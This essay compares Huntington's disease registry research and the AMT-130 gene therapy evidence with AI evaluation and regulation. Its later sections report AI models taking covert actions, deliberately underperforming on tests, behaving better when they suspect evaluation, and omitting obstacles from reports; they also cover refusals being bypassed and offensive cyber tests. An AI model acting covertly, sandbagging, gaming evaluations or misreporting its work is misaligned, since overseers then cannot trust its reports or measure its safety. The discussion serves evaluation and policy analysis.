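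These two studies show that researchers can measure the gene without telling the person the result, whereas an ordinary predictive test does both. The woman in the earlier example would end up 5 points worse off after a test, entirely because of the dread she would feel on hearing the result. If she joins Enroll-HD as "genotype unknown", researchers get the measurement and she gives up a morning a year. The usefulness of her gene to research is therefore no reason to tell her the result, and the low uptake of predictive testing need not leave researchers short of people to study.

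A study that enrolled only people who had taken the test would probably be worse because it would include few non-carriers, and researchers need non-carriers from the same families as carriers to separate the effects of the gene from those of age and upbringing. *Characterization of a Large Group of Individuals with Huntington Disease* describes 625 relatives in the COHORT study who had no diagnosis, of whom 336 had never sought a predictive test. Among those who had sought one, 86% carried the expansion, compared with 33% of those who had not. Only 41 of the 265 non-carriers had taken the test, perhaps because people who get a good result lose interest in visiting a Huntington's clinic.

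### From a registry to a drug target

The clearest case of untreated patients pointing researchers towards a remedy is the search for genes that bring the disease on earlier or later. It starts from a prediction. Huntington's researchers often combine age and repeat length into a single number, the CAP score, which Sathe and colleagues give as:

CAP = age × (CAG − 30) / 6.49

The divisor makes the score equal 100 at the estimated age of onset. A woman with 43 repeats scores about 50 at age 25 and 100 at about age 50. With 46 repeats, she would reach 100 at about 41.

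People fall ill earlier or later than their repeat length predicts. To find out why, geneticists searched samples from more than 9,000 carriers, most of them in Enroll-HD, for genetic variants associated with the gap between predicted and actual age of onset. They found three signals at two genes, FAN1 and MLH1, which both help maintain DNA. Drug developers have since started programmes on DNA repair genes. The people who gave blood had no treatment to gain from it at the time, but without them the developers might not have known where to look.

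But the method needs an actual age of onset, so it depends on people who have already fallen ill, none of whom had to learn their test result while they were healthy.

Registry data can also mislead researchers. Sathe and colleagues mention that Enroll-HD participants who take antidepressants tend to decline faster, even after statistical adjustment for other differences. The drugs might speed up the disease. It seems at least as likely that people who decline faster are more often depressed and so get more prescriptions. Anyone who compares treated with untreated people in a registry faces this problem, and it has been an issue for AMT-130 from the start.

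### How a registry became the comparison group for AMT-130

The company uniQure began testing the gene therapy AMT-130 in a small American trial. Surgeons gave the therapy to 16 randomly assigned people and performed a sham operation, which delivered no drug, on 10 others. The comparison lasted only a year, after which four people from the sham group received the therapy. Untreated patients lose about half a point a year on the trial's main scale, so a one-year comparison with ten controls was unlikely to show whether the therapy worked.

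For longer comparisons, uniQure combined the American patients with 13 from a European trial that had no control group, and looked for similar patients in the Enroll-HD registry. It matched them using propensity scores, which estimate the probability that a person with certain recorded characteristics would be in the treated group. Comparing people with similar scores removes the effect of recorded differences, such as age or disease severity, but not of unrecorded ones. For instance, people who volunteer for experimental brain surgery might have more help at home.

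The FDA at first accepted this plan. According to *Huntington's disease clinical trials update* (2025), the agency agreed in late 2024 that a comparison with untreated people outside the trial could be the primary evidence for an application. It also accepted the main scale, which combines ratings of everyday functioning and movement with two tests of thinking.

uniQure (2025) reported the three-year results that September. A year later, uniQure (2026) added more patients, a fourth year and an updated version of the registry. The table covers people on the high dose. Slowing is the share of the registry patients' decline that the treated patients avoided, so 0.38 against 1.52 gives 75%. The p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if the treatment did nothing.

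| | 36 months (2025) | 36 months (2026) | 48 months (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treated patients | 12 | 15 | 12 |
| Their average change | −0.38 | −0.28 | −0.90 |
| Change in registry patients | −1.52 | −1.39 | −1.61 |
| Slowing | 75% | 80% | 44% |
| p-value | 0.003 | 0.005 | 0.144 |

The fourth-year figure is not statistically significant. BioSpace's *UniQure crashes as Huntington’s gene therapy shows less slowing of disease* reports that uniQure's shares fell by as much as 38% on the news.

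uniQure puts much of the blame on the registry. By 48 months, 53% of the data on the matched patients were missing, and the company found that the people who stopped coming had been declining faster than those who stayed. This can certainly make a drug look worse. Suppose half the untreated patients decline by 1 point and half by 3, an average of 2. If so many of the fast decliners drop out that three quarters of those left are slow decliners, the average falls to 1.5. A drug that holds the decline to 1 point then seems to slow the disease by 33% when it really slows it by 50%.

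However, missing registry patients can't explain the decline in the treated patients. The twelve people in the 48-month column are presumably the twelve whom uniQure reported on in 2025. If so, they lost 0.38 points in their first three years and another 0.52 in the fourth. Using the earlier version of the registry, the company still found only 54% slowing at four years. By that comparison, the patients seem to have kept most of the benefit from the first three years but not added to it. With only twelve people, one or two patients having a bad year could account for much of the change.

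The other evidence is also mixed. On the rating of everyday functioning alone, the slowing was still 61%. Patients on the high dose did better than patients on the low dose, which uniQure sees as a sign that the drug works. But the low-dose group declined by 1.94 points, more than the registry patients matched to the high-dose group. Either the registry understates the normal decline, as uniQure believes, or the low-dose patients were unlucky, or the low dose harmed them. HDBuzz's *AMT-130 at Four Years* calls the data positive overall but advises caution about the 44%, because so few people have reached four years.

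### The regulator's reversals

The FDA changed its position twice on whether a registry could replace a control group. In November 2025, five weeks after the three-year results, it told uniQure that it no longer considered the comparison adequate. In March, uniQure (2026) announced that the agency strongly recommended a new randomised trial with a sham operation, in which no one would know who had received the drug. BioSpace reports that the FDA's commissioner, Marty Makary, had meanwhile told CNBC about a treatment, widely assumed to be AMT-130, that showed no benefit at the end of its randomised period. Makary had left by June, and the agency then agreed that an application based on the existing data was "reasonable", in the words of uniQure (2026).

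The three-year data stayed the same, but the agency's leadership changed, and so did the weight the agency gave to an untreated group that was not randomly assigned. Makary's reported complaint was weak, because a year was too short for a slow disease. The agency's concern about the registry was more serious, and the fourth year has made it look more reasonable, because the result now depends heavily on which version of the registry uniQure uses.

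A randomised trial will follow in any case. HDBuzz describes a planned study of about 200 people, two thirds of whom will receive AMT-130 while the rest receive standard care. Its main measure will be everyday functioning after three years. Random assignment should remove the doubt about whether the groups are comparable. But patients will know whether they have had brain surgery, and hope could affect how they and their families describe the patients' ability to work or manage money.

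The FDA aims to decide by 1 May 2027, long before that study has results. BioSpace reports that the agency tentatively plans to convene outside advisers before deciding.

### Whether AMT-130 supports predictive testing

The comparison used to evaluate AMT-130 doesn't support the argument that testing for Huntington's without a treatment eventually proves useful. uniQure describes the patients it treated as having early manifest disease, which means they already had symptoms. Huntington's Disease News' *Gene therapy AMT-130 slows Huntington's progression by 75%* reports that researchers matched "untreated Huntington's patients" from a registry to the treated patients on clinical as well as demographic features, so the comparison patients must have been ill too, or nearly all of them.

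A doctor can diagnose such people from their movements and confirm the diagnosis with a gene test, so they did not need to learn their status twenty years earlier. AMT-130 is therefore good evidence for the value of observing patients and measuring their genes when no treatment exists, but it is hardly evidence for the value of predictive testing.

Predictive results become more important when researchers want to treat people before symptoms begin. A drug that protects brain cells may do most good while the cells are still healthy, so Enroll-HD has been trying to recruit more young carriers without symptoms. *Clinical Outcomes and Selection Criteria for Prodromal Huntington's Disease Trials* used records of 3,974 carriers without a diagnosis (3,557 from Enroll-HD and 417 from COHORT) to study what trials of early treatment should measure and whom they should enrol.

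This preparation matters because prevention trials can easily be too small. *Design considerations for C9orf72 disease prevention trials* examines this problem for a gene variant that can cause motor neuron disease or frontotemporal dementia. Unpublished data suggest that 3% to 4% of carriers over 45 develop symptoms each year. To detect a drug that halves this rate, a trial would need at least 500 carriers and five years. If half of them took the drug, about 20 of the 250 treated people would fall ill, compared with roughly 40 of the 250 untreated. If researchers could identify carriers who were twice as likely to fall ill soon, they would need only about half as many people. They can learn to identify such carriers only by following people with the variant who receive no treatment.

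The groundwork for a trial can use results concealed from participants, as PHAROS did, but the trial usually can't. If only carriers are eligible, anyone who gets in learns that she is a carrier. Researchers testing a pill could avoid this by also enrolling non-carriers and giving all of them a placebo, but doing the same with brain surgery would mean operating on healthy people who could never benefit.

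People who know they are carriers may also be more willing to volunteer. In the small Amsterdam study of familial dementia by van der Schaar and colleagues, patients with a positive result more often said they had registered for research. But there were only six such patients, and most patients in the study were already ill, so this is very weak evidence.

People who have declined the test for years may now take it to get into a study, and Georgetown's Karen Anderson worries that clinicians could be leading them into a test that is not in their own interest. The concern is greatest for non-carriers and for carriers whom the trial rejects for some other reason, because they take on the burden of knowing their result without getting a place in the trial.

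A woman who wants to help research can also wait to be tested. She can contribute through Enroll-HD without learning her result, then take the test if a trial opens for people without symptoms. As with future treatments, waiting keeps her options open. The research argument for predictive testing is much stronger once there is a candidate remedy to try.

### Testing a remedy on an AI model

AI developers can use an evaluation for much the same purposes as a registry. The evaluation gives them examples of the fault, a way to count how often it occurs, and a baseline to compare with after an attempted repair. In some ways their job is far easier than uniQure's. They can copy a model, apply the remedy to one copy and give both copies the same tasks. They need no propensity scores, no models drop out, and they get results in days or weeks.

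*Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, which OpenAI and the evaluation company Apollo Research published in September 2025, describes a remedy for covert actions by AI models, such as secretly breaking a rule or deliberately doing badly on a test. The researchers tested models for these actions, then trained them to reason about written rules against such behaviour before acting. They then retested the models on 26 evaluations, which covered more than 180 settings and were meant to differ greatly from the training tasks. The rate of covert actions by o3, one of OpenAI's leading models at the time, fell from 13% to 0.4%.

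No remedy for this fault was ready when the testers first found it, but the finding gave them a specific problem to work on and a way to tell whether they had fixed it. Working together also helped the two organisations, because Apollo could not have retrained OpenAI's model by itself.

The gain held on unfamiliar tests, which is not true of many repairs. It is less certain that the gain held outside tests. The researchers still found some bad behaviour when they made further attempts to provoke it. The models also often mentioned in their written reasoning that they might be in an evaluation, and the researchers found evidence that this awareness made covert actions rarer. They could not rule out that it explained part of the improvement.

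Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that after training the model recognises 90% of the tests as tests and never misbehaves in those. In the other 10%, it acts covertly 4% of the time. The evaluators will measure a rate of 0.4%, but in ordinary use, where nothing looks like a test, the rate would be 4%, ten times as high. That might still be an improvement on the untrained model, but the developer would greatly overestimate the model's safety. A similar problem arises in trials when patients know that they have had the real operation, although a patient's hopes can't stop chorea whenever a doctor is present.

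### Repairs that only fix the test

A developer can also make a model pass a test without removing the fault the test was meant to detect. Suppose there are 100 ways to get a model to help with a cyberattack, and the evaluation covers 20 of them. Training against those 20 could reduce the measured failure rate to zero while the other 80 still work. A careful developer would train on one set of examples and re-test on another. After several rounds, the second set also becomes unreliable, because the developer keeps whichever repair does best on it and so begins to fit the model to that set as well.

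Huntington's researchers are less exposed to this problem because a drug can't learn the contents of a rating scale. But it can improve a laboratory marker without helping the patient, which is one reason to measure whether patients can still work and look after themselves.

OpenAI's repair work on GPT-6 Astra is also hard to judge because Astra was compared with an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra refused far more forbidden cyber work, but other differences between the two models may account for some of the improvement, just as differences between volunteers and registry patients may account for some of AMT-130's apparent effect. Testing a single model with and without the new safeguards would show their effect more clearly.

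A repair can have side effects that repeating the original test would miss. Five people on the high dose of AMT-130 had serious inflammation of the nervous system that the investigators linked to the treatment, although all recovered. The tighter cyber restrictions on GPT-6.2 Astra made the model less useful for permitted security work.

Some findings lead to no repair, or to none before release. OpenAI, for example, launched GPT-6.2 Astra while still investigating why the model left obstacles out of its reports. Outside evaluators are even less able to make repairs. Britain's AI Security Institute got past an open model's refusals but had no power to retrain the model. Finding a remedy can also take a long time even when everybody wants one, as it has since the discovery of the Huntington's gene.

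### Testing or working on the remedy

Testing uses money and skilled people that could otherwise go toward remedies, so critics can accept that detection helps and still argue that working directly on remedies would help more. Whether they are right depends mainly on how many candidate remedies there are and how hard it is to tell which of them works.

Suppose a team has enough money to develop ten candidate remedies, exactly one of which works. If it spends everything on development, it will have all ten but no way to tell them apart, so it has a 10% chance of picking the right one. If it spends the cost of four candidates on a good test, it can develop only six, but it will recognise the one that works if it is among them, which raises its chance of success to 60%. Spending the cost of another four on a more refined test would leave money for only two candidates and reduce the chance to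 20%.

The example assumes that nobody can see whether a remedy works without a test. This is nearly true of Huntington's disease, because patients decline slowly and at different rates, and a doctor who treated twelve people would struggle to know whether she had helped them. The CHDI Foundation, a nonprofit whose sole purpose is to develop treatments for the disease, funds the Enroll-HD registry with money it could have spent on drugs. The foundation has no obvious reason to prefer observation for its own sake, so its choice is some evidence, though not proof, that the registry is worth the cost.

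The registry may also have saved time. If the FDA approves AMT-130 in May 2027, patients could begin treatment more than two and a half years before the randomised trial can report, since nobody in that trial will reach the three-year mark before the end of 2029. If the drug is effective, that is a large benefit for someone already losing the ability to work. If it isn't, people persuaded partly by the registry data will have had brain surgery without benefit during those years.

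A registry is useful to many developers, which strengthens the case for funding it. By 2021, researchers had downloaded Enroll-HD's standard datasets 632 times. A single drug company would have had little reason to follow 25,000 people for the benefit of its competitors. An AI evaluation could also serve many developers, but sharing it makes it easier for them to train on the test, so the evaluators would have to keep part of it secret or keep writing new versions.

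For AI, the right balance between testing and working on a remedy probably depends on the fault. A model that misbehaves covertly may look well behaved, so developers can't make much progress on a remedy without a test. But if users can easily talk a model out of its refusals, anyone who tries can see the failure. Another evaluation confirming it would add little, and the people who would have run it could do more good by working on the safeguard and keeping one fresh set of tests to check the result.

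## Using AI evaluation results to make regulation

An outside evaluator who finds a dangerous capability usually can't fix the model, but a government could respond to the finding by requiring developers to restrict their models, or banks and power companies to strengthen their defences. Testing could therefore be worthwhile even if the developer has no safeguard, as long as the result leads to a rule that officials would not otherwise have made.

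### From a test result to a rule

A result has to get through four stages before it protects anyone:

1. Disclosure. The evaluator publishes the finding or shares it with government.
2. Judgment. Officials decide that it matters for something they are responsible for.
3. Rule. They change whom a rule covers, what triggers it or when it takes effect.
4. Conduct. Companies behave differently because of the rule.

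Disclosure can fail because a developer withholds what it knows. In February 2023, Microsoft launched Bing Chat, a chatbot that sometimes threatened its users. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) complain in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on its cause.

Officials who see an evaluation result may disagree about what it means. In *The AI Eval Political Economy*, Leicht compares evaluation results to the drawing that some people see as a rabbit and others as a duck. People who already worry about a capability take a successful test as confirmation, while those who don't reply that the model only did what the testers told it to do.

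Officials who take the danger seriously may still think existing rules cover it, or industry may talk them out of a new rule. Companies may also ignore a rule that nobody enforces. If each of the four stages had a 70% chance of success, only about 24% of results would change anyone's conduct.

Even when a rule cites a test, the test may not have influenced the rule, because the official who wrote it may have cited the test to support a decision she had already made.

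### How British officials used the Mythos result

On 7 April 2026, the American developer Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too dangerous for general release. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested it on "The Last Ones", a simulated company network that an attacker takes over in 32 steps. AISI estimates the attack would take a human 20 hours.

The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos was the first model to complete the institute's test attack on a network, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. But the network had no active defenders, and the model wasn't penalized for setting off alarms. The institute concluded that Mythos could attack small, weakly defended companies once it had access to their networks,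 but the institute couldn't say for sure whether the model could attack well-defended ones.

The result reached ministers almost immediately. On 15 April, the technology secretary and the security minister wrote an open letter to business leaders, *AI cyber threats* (Kendall and Jarvis, 2026). They cited AISI's finding that Mythos was substantially more capable at cyber offence than any model it had assessed before. They asked companies to discuss cyber risk at board level, get the government-backed Cyber Essentials certificate and sign up for a free early-warning service.

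The Mythos result had a documented influence on what ministers said, but the letter created no rule. The ministers acknowledged that the steps they wanted were the same ones they recommended against ordinary attacks. They also mentioned the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, but it was already going through Parliament, so the Mythos result can't have prompted it.

Ofcom, the communications regulator, went a little further six days later in a letter to the operators of essential services it oversees. Black (2026), in *Cyber Security implications of Frontier AI*, cited the evaluation and told the operators to assess the risks from the newest models and take "appropriate mitigating action" under their existing security duties. She added that Ofcom would contact them to review their progress.

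Ofcom's letter is probably the best British example of a test result affecting regulation. A duty to take appropriate security measures can become more demanding without any change in the law, because what is appropriate depends on how dangerous attackers are. Operators who had read the letter could hardly claim later that they didn't know about the threat.

### What financial regulators did

The Bank of England's governor, Andrew Bailey, was alarmed by Mythos from the beginning. City AM's *Bank of England* quotes his worry that Anthropic might have discovered how to "crack the whole cyber risk world open". He spoke a few days after Britain's AI minister had publicised AISI's finding that Mythos was the most capable model it had tested, so AISI may have influenced him, but his wording suggests he was reacting to Anthropic's own announcement.

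On 15 May, the Financial Conduct Authority, the Bank and the Treasury issued a joint statement telling financial firms how to prepare. They wanted boards to understand the risks and firms to repair more software flaws, faster. They did not mention AISI, and said they were reinforcing existing messages and did not intend to introduce new expectations. The statement came after the Mythos result, but it is not evidence that the result influenced them.

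By July, the Bank was considering changes to its requirements. In *Letter from the Governor to Dame Meg Hillier*, Bailey (2026) told the chair of Parliament's Treasury Committee that a coming consultation on cyber risk would consider frontier AI. He cited AISI's test of another model, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, as evidence of a step change in capability. The Bank was also considering whether to expect firms to be able to recover from worse attacks than before. For example, a bank might need to be able to rebuild a critical system from nothing in an isolated environment, or have a stand-in facility that could provide a minimum service.

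If the consultation produces a requirement like that, AISI's tests will have helped to change a rule, though not on their own. Bailey also drew on what the Bank's supervisors had learned from firms, and he noted Anthropic's claim to have used Mythos to find 23,019 possible flaws in open-source software.

A stricter rule might also do harm. Bailey warned that a flood of newly discovered software flaws could disrupt the financial system even if nobody attacked it, because firms that rush repairs make mistakes and cause outages. A regulator who responds to a test result by demanding faster repairs has to weigh the risk of outages against the risk of an attack.

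That July, the European Systemic Risk Board, which watches for threats to the whole financial system, used The Last Ones as evidence in *Addressing frontier AI models with cyber capabilities from a financial stability perspective* (2026). The board noted that models released at the end of 2025 completed 34% of the test on average, while the latest ones could complete all of it. It concluded that the EU financial system faced a structural increase in cyber risk, with no fully effective framework for mitigating it. It treated the lack of such a framework as a reason for AI companies, software makers, banks and authorities to start working on one together.

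*Frontier AI Models Could Strain Cyber Resilience in the Financial System* (2026), a notice from Malta's financial regulator, the MFSA, reports that the European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB) raised its rating of systemic cyber risk from "elevated" in March to "severe" in June and issued a warning in July. The Mythos test took place between the two ratings, but so did the launch of GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's own disclosures. The board can't compel banks or AI developers to act, so its warning will protect people only if others act on it.

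### What happened to the finding on the way

Officials did not always report the same result. Kendall and Jarvis called Mythos "substantially" more capable than its predecessors, while Black, citing the same institute, wrote "incrementally". The BIS, an organisation owned by the world's central banks, reports a 68.6% success rate for Mythos on AISI's expert-level tasks, but AISI's post gives 73%. The ESRB correctly states that the latest models can complete every step, but leaves out that Mythos failed to finish in seven of its ten attempts.

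The ministers also wrote that AISI thought AI capabilities were doubling every four months, faster than its February estimate of 4.7 months. Doubling every four months means eightfold growth in a year, compared with almost sixfold at the February rate. The ministers may have had a newer figure. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports that Mythos and GPT-5.5 had since beaten the February trend, though nobody knew whether the jump would last.

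Later accounts preserved the most important caveat better than the numbers. Bailey told Parliament that success in a simulation doesn't by itself show that a model could reliably attack well-defended targets. UK Finance (2026), the banks' trade association, repeated this caveat when it summarised the Bank's July financial stability report for its members.

It is much less clear whether any of this changed what companies do. Bloomberg's *UK Banks ‘Prepared’ for Mythos Risk, Industry Group Says* (2026) reports that a group of financial institutions convened by the Bank discussed Mythos on 22 April, a week after the ministers' letter, and announced that the industry was "prepared". Less than three months later, Bailey was asking whether the industry's standard of recovery was still adequate. Perhaps the group only meant that banks had plans in place. A better measure would be whether more companies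 got Cyber Essentials certificates, or repaired known flaws faster, after the letter than in the months before it.

### Laws that call for evaluations

A law can require evaluations without being based on evaluation results. The EU's AI Act, for example, came into force in August 2024, long before AISI tested Mythos. It requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them and reduce serious risks. The law presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, a number the developer can calculate before anyone tests what the model can do.

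Test results can still affect how the Act works. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce these rules. It can evaluate a model, or appoint independent experts to do so, when the developer's documents don't show whether the developer is complying or when the Commission wants to investigate a serious risk. A panel of scientists can prompt such an investigation by raising an alert. If the Commission finds a serious risk, it can require the developer to reduce the risk, restrict the model or withdraw the model from the market. It can also update the computing threshold and add benchmarks to it.

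No test of Mythos shaped the EU's law, but a similar finding could now lead to an investigation and then a binding order. An evaluation under this power would need far fewer steps to change conduct than AISI's did, because the same authority would receive the result and decide how to respond.

The Commission would have trouble testing a model or ordering its withdrawal if the model weren't on the European market. The ESRB reported in July that Anthropic had withdrawn its latest models from European users, citing American export controls. Criminals could still use a stolen copy of such a model against a European bank.

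New York's RAISE Act also came before the Mythos result, so AISI's 2026 findings can't be why the state adopted it. The legislature passed the act in June 2025, the governor signed it that December, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. It will give regulators information by requiring large developers to publish plans for assessing and managing catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents.

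Illinois's SB 315 needs the same check. If legislators settled its terms after April 2026, the Mythos result could have influenced those terms, but the dates alone would not show that it did. A sponsor citing the result in debate, or an amendment that changed a threshold because of it, would be stronger evidence.

Some defenders of evaluation credit evaluators with helping to pass AI laws in several places. That may be true, but evaluators can help by explaining to legislators which tests are feasible, whatever the tests have found. Such advice is a benefit of having people who know how to evaluate models, and it doesn't establish that any particular result was worth obtaining.

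### Whether rules should wait for evidence

Many people think that a government should regulate AI only once somebody has demonstrated the danger. When California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed the AI safety bill SB 1047 in 2024, he wrote that regulation must rest on empirical evidence and science. *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* takes a more moderate position, calling for a high standard of evidence for policies that commit a government heavily, which leaves room for lighter measures.

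There is a good case for requiring evidence of danger before limiting AI models. Limits cost money, may stop useful products and are hard to repeal. If legislators guess wrong about the danger, they may burden harmless models and miss the harmful ones. The investor Martin Casado adds that rules should address the extra risk from AI compared with existing computer systems, and much of that risk was still hypothetical when he wrote.

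Casper and colleagues accept that evidence is essential but argue that demanding too much of it before acting makes it harder to get. Developers hold much of the relevant information and have little reason to publish what embarrasses them. Researchers also study what is easy to measure. For example, they can detect a model's insults against an ethnic group more easily than subtler prejudice in the associations it makes. The companies that would have to obey new rules also employ or fund many of the people who study whether those rules are necessary.

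Casper and colleagues also describe how industries delayed regulation of tobacco, acid rain, damage to the ozone layer and climate change by insisting the science wasn't settled. That history is a reason to be suspicious when a company asks for more research, but it doesn't show that every such request is insincere. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that the people calling for evidence about AI include academics and politicians with different motives.

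They propose that governments first regulate to get information, and they list 15 objectives for policies that would help governments identify and study risks. They found that the EU, the UK, the United States, China and three other countries could all do more. A rule that makes a developer report its test results needs less justification than one that forbids it to release a model, because the reporting rule does less harm if the danger turns out not to be real.

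An example shows why the two sides disagree less than they seem to. Suppose a new kind of model has a 10% chance of being dangerous and causing harm of 100. A strict limit would prevent the harm but cost 30 whether or not the model is dangerous. Without more information, the government is better off waiting, because its expected loss is then 10 (10% of 100) rather than 30. Now suppose it can require developers to run a perfect test and report the result, at a cost of 2, and impose the limit only if the test shows that the model is dangerous. Its expected loss falls to 5, which is 2 for the test plus 3 for the limit (10% of 30).

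Someone who wants evidence before the government imposes limits should therefore support the reporting rule. But if the government wouldn't impose the limit even after a bad result, it would lose 12, which is worse than having no reporting rule. Casper and colleagues' proposal depends on a regulator that is able and willing to act on what it learns before the harm occurs.

### Reporting results before and after safeguards

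A regulator also needs to know which version of the model the evaluators tested. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) argue in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* that developers should report results with and without safeguards. Results without safeguards estimate what someone could do with the model if its safeguards failed, while results with them estimate what an ordinary user could do.

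Suppose two models each help with 2% of requests for a cyberattack when tested with their safeguards on. The first could help with far more but refuses, while the second attempts the requests but usually fails. If thieves steal both models and remove the refusals, the first might help with 80% of requests while the second still helps with 2%. A regulator who sees only the scores with safeguards on can't tell which company needs better security.

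Bowen and colleagues work through the combinations, which lead to different decisions.

| | Model reliably refuses dangerous requests | Model often complies |
|---|---|---|
| No dangerous capability found | Probably safe to release, even as an open model | May be safe now, but needs better safeguards before a stronger successor |
| Dangerous capability found | May be safe as a controlled service, with strong protection against theft | Not safe to release in any form until the safeguards improve |

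Reporting test results from both before and after a developer adds safeguards is useful even when no effective safeguard exists. If a model helps with 80% of harmful requests before the safeguards are added and 75% afterwards, the regulator learns that they barely work. It could then restrict who may use the model instead of relying on refusals. The 75% figure alone would not show how much the safeguards had reduced the rate.

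The comparison has limits, because either test can miss what a more skilled attacker would achieve. Publishing the details might also help attackers, so Bowen and colleagues want developers to give full results to approved government bodies and meet only minimum standards of public reporting. In early 2025 they found that companies rarely tested models both with and without safeguards, and that outside evaluators mostly tested models with safeguards on. AISI has since tested OpenAI's leading models with their cyber safeguards off, so the access they wanted is at least possible.

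The second draft of the code of practice for the EU's AI Act called for reports that compare a model's risk with and without safeguards, though Bowen and colleagues warned that later drafts might drop this. California's SB 1047 did not explicitly require results for both cases.

### Evaluators' dependence on developers

Critics of evaluation doubt that evaluators are independent enough for a government to rely on. Developers often decide whether, when and on what terms an outside evaluator gets access to a model, and an evaluator who publicly criticises a developer might not get access to its next one. Many evaluators have also worked for AI companies. Leicht adds that some evaluation organisations share funders with the groups lobbying governments to require evaluations, which gives opponents an easy criticism to make.

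Leicht thinks dependent evaluators often face pressure to find that models are dangerous rather than safe. A frightening result gets press attention and can flatter the developer by implying that its model is powerful. Mythos may be an example, since AISI's finding supported Anthropic's claim to have built something extraordinary. However, AISI is a government body and published the model's failures alongside its successes.

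It is hard for evaluators to avoid employing people from AI companies, since few others know how to test these models. Financial regulators hire from banks for the same reason. The need for the developer's permission is easier to remove. An evaluator with a legal right to test a model, which the European Commission now has, doesn't have to please the developer to get access. Leicht also suggests separating the organisations that carry out evaluations from those that argue for requiring them.

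### Passed tests and false reassurance

A model's failure on a test doesn't prove that the model is safe, though officials may think it does. In April, for example, Mythos failed to finish AISI's other simulated attack, Cooling Tower, which involves industrial control systems. That result might have reassured an official responsible for power stations. But Shah (2026), in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*, reports that in May a newer version of Mythos finished Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts.

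AISI had tried to prevent this misunderstanding by explaining in April that Mythos got stuck in the office-computer part of the simulation, so the failure didn't necessarily show that the model was bad at attacking industrial equipment. But an official who reads only a summary may not see that explanation.

Casper and colleagues give the example of the space shuttle Challenger, which had flown successfully nine times before it exploded in 1986. Those successes helped persuade engineers to neglect safety warnings.

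False reassurance can make testing worse than not testing. In the earlier example, suppose the test catches only half of the dangerous models. The government then expects to lose 8.5: 2 for the test, 1.5 for limits on the dangerous models it catches and 5 from those it misses. That is still less than the loss of 10 without a test. But suppose a pass also encourages hospitals and banks to use the model so widely that a dangerous one does twice as much harm. The expected loss then rises to 13.5, which is more than the loss without a test.

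A regulator could impose limits after bad results but keep its other precautions in place after good ones, rather than treating a pass as permission. This would give up some of the benefit of testing, since safe models would face restrictions they didn't need, but a danger the tests missed would do less damage.

### Testing in place of limits

Some critics object that evaluation has become a substitute for limiting what companies may build. They think that if a technology might cause a catastrophe, the company developing it should have to prove it is safe. Under current practice, the company can continue until somebody else proves that a particular model is dangerous. Evaluation also uses money and expertise that could go towards campaigning for stricter laws.

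Leicht is more sympathetic to evaluation but worries that governments and companies are getting used to ignoring it. When he wrote, no jurisdiction required a model to achieve particular evaluation results before release, and evaluators rarely recommended for or against a release. If their alarming results describe a present danger, he argues, evaluators should be demanding that companies stop. If the results only show where the technology is heading, he thinks publicizing them dramatically will make people less likely to believe a later warning.

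This problem has already come up with Mythos. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* describes sceptics who point out that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber tests and was launched without causing a catastrophe. This is weak evidence that the tests were wrong. AISI had claimed only that Mythos could attack weakly defended networks, and one launch without a catastrophe doesn't show what will happen as more people get such models. But the sceptics' argument is easy to make in a legislature, and it becomes more persuasive with each release that isn't followed by a disaster.

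Leicht proposes that somebody, not necessarily the evaluator, attach a recommendation to each result, ranging from unrestricted release to no release. They should also state whether the result concerns the danger from the current model or the direction of the technology. People could later check whether the warning was justified. For Mythos, such a statement might have separated the threat to poorly defended companies in April from the threat that better models would pose to everyone else.

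Defenders of evaluation reply that most countries allow companies to release AI models unless a law forbids it, so somebody has to persuade legislators to act in any case. A law that limits dangerous models also needs people who can identify them. Legislators may find such a law easier to pass if experienced evaluators already exist, since they only have to require companies to cooperate with those evaluators. This is plausible, but it assumes that legislators won't treat voluntary testing as a reason to leave the law unchanged.

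### Whether results persuade officials

Campaigners for stricter laws also claim that technical results don't persuade politicians. In their experience, a plain warning from leading scientists works better than a test score. A minister can immediately understand an expert's warning that AI might kill everyone, whereas a result of 22 steps out of 32 needs a lot of explaining.

The British response to Mythos counts against the strongest version of this claim. Two ministers cited AISI's finding eight days after Anthropic announced the model, and Ofcom used the finding to tell essential services what their existing duties required. But the ministers may have found it persuasive partly because the government runs AISI. Officials might give less weight to a result from a charity or a private company, particularly one that depended on the developer for access.

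Test results may also be more likely to lead officials to ask for precautions than to restrict AI companies. Both letters told possible victims of an attack to defend themselves, which is much easier for a government than telling a developer to stop. UK Government pages from the following week report that Jarvis was asking leading AI companies to help build the country's cyber defences, so the government was approaching them as partners. It would probably take more than another test score to persuade the government to limit those companies, especially if a rival country would let them carry on.

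## Using AI evaluation results to coordinate developers

AI companies face the same problem with each other that governments face with foreign rivals. A developer that holds back a dangerous model alone may lose customers without making the public much safer. Two developers might both be willing to hold back if each could count on the other to do the same. A test result could help by giving them the same reason to stop at the same time.

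### A game with two developers

Suppose two companies have each built a model with the same dangerous capability, and neither has an effective safeguard. Each has to hold its model back or release it without knowing what the other will do. The table shows the points a company gets from each choice.

| | Rival holds back | Rival releases |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 4 | 0 |
| Release | 3 or 5 | 1 |

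If releasing alone is worth 3 to a company and joint restraint is worth 4, neither company wants to release while the other holds back. But each still has to trust the other, because a company whose rival releases gets 0 by holding back and 1 by releasing too. With these numbers, a company should hold back only if it thinks its rival is more than 50% likely to do the same.

When releasing alone is worth 5, a company does better by releasing whether or not its rival does. Both therefore release and get 1 each, although each would get 4 if both held back. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and another test showing the danger won't help if the companies have already taken the danger into account.

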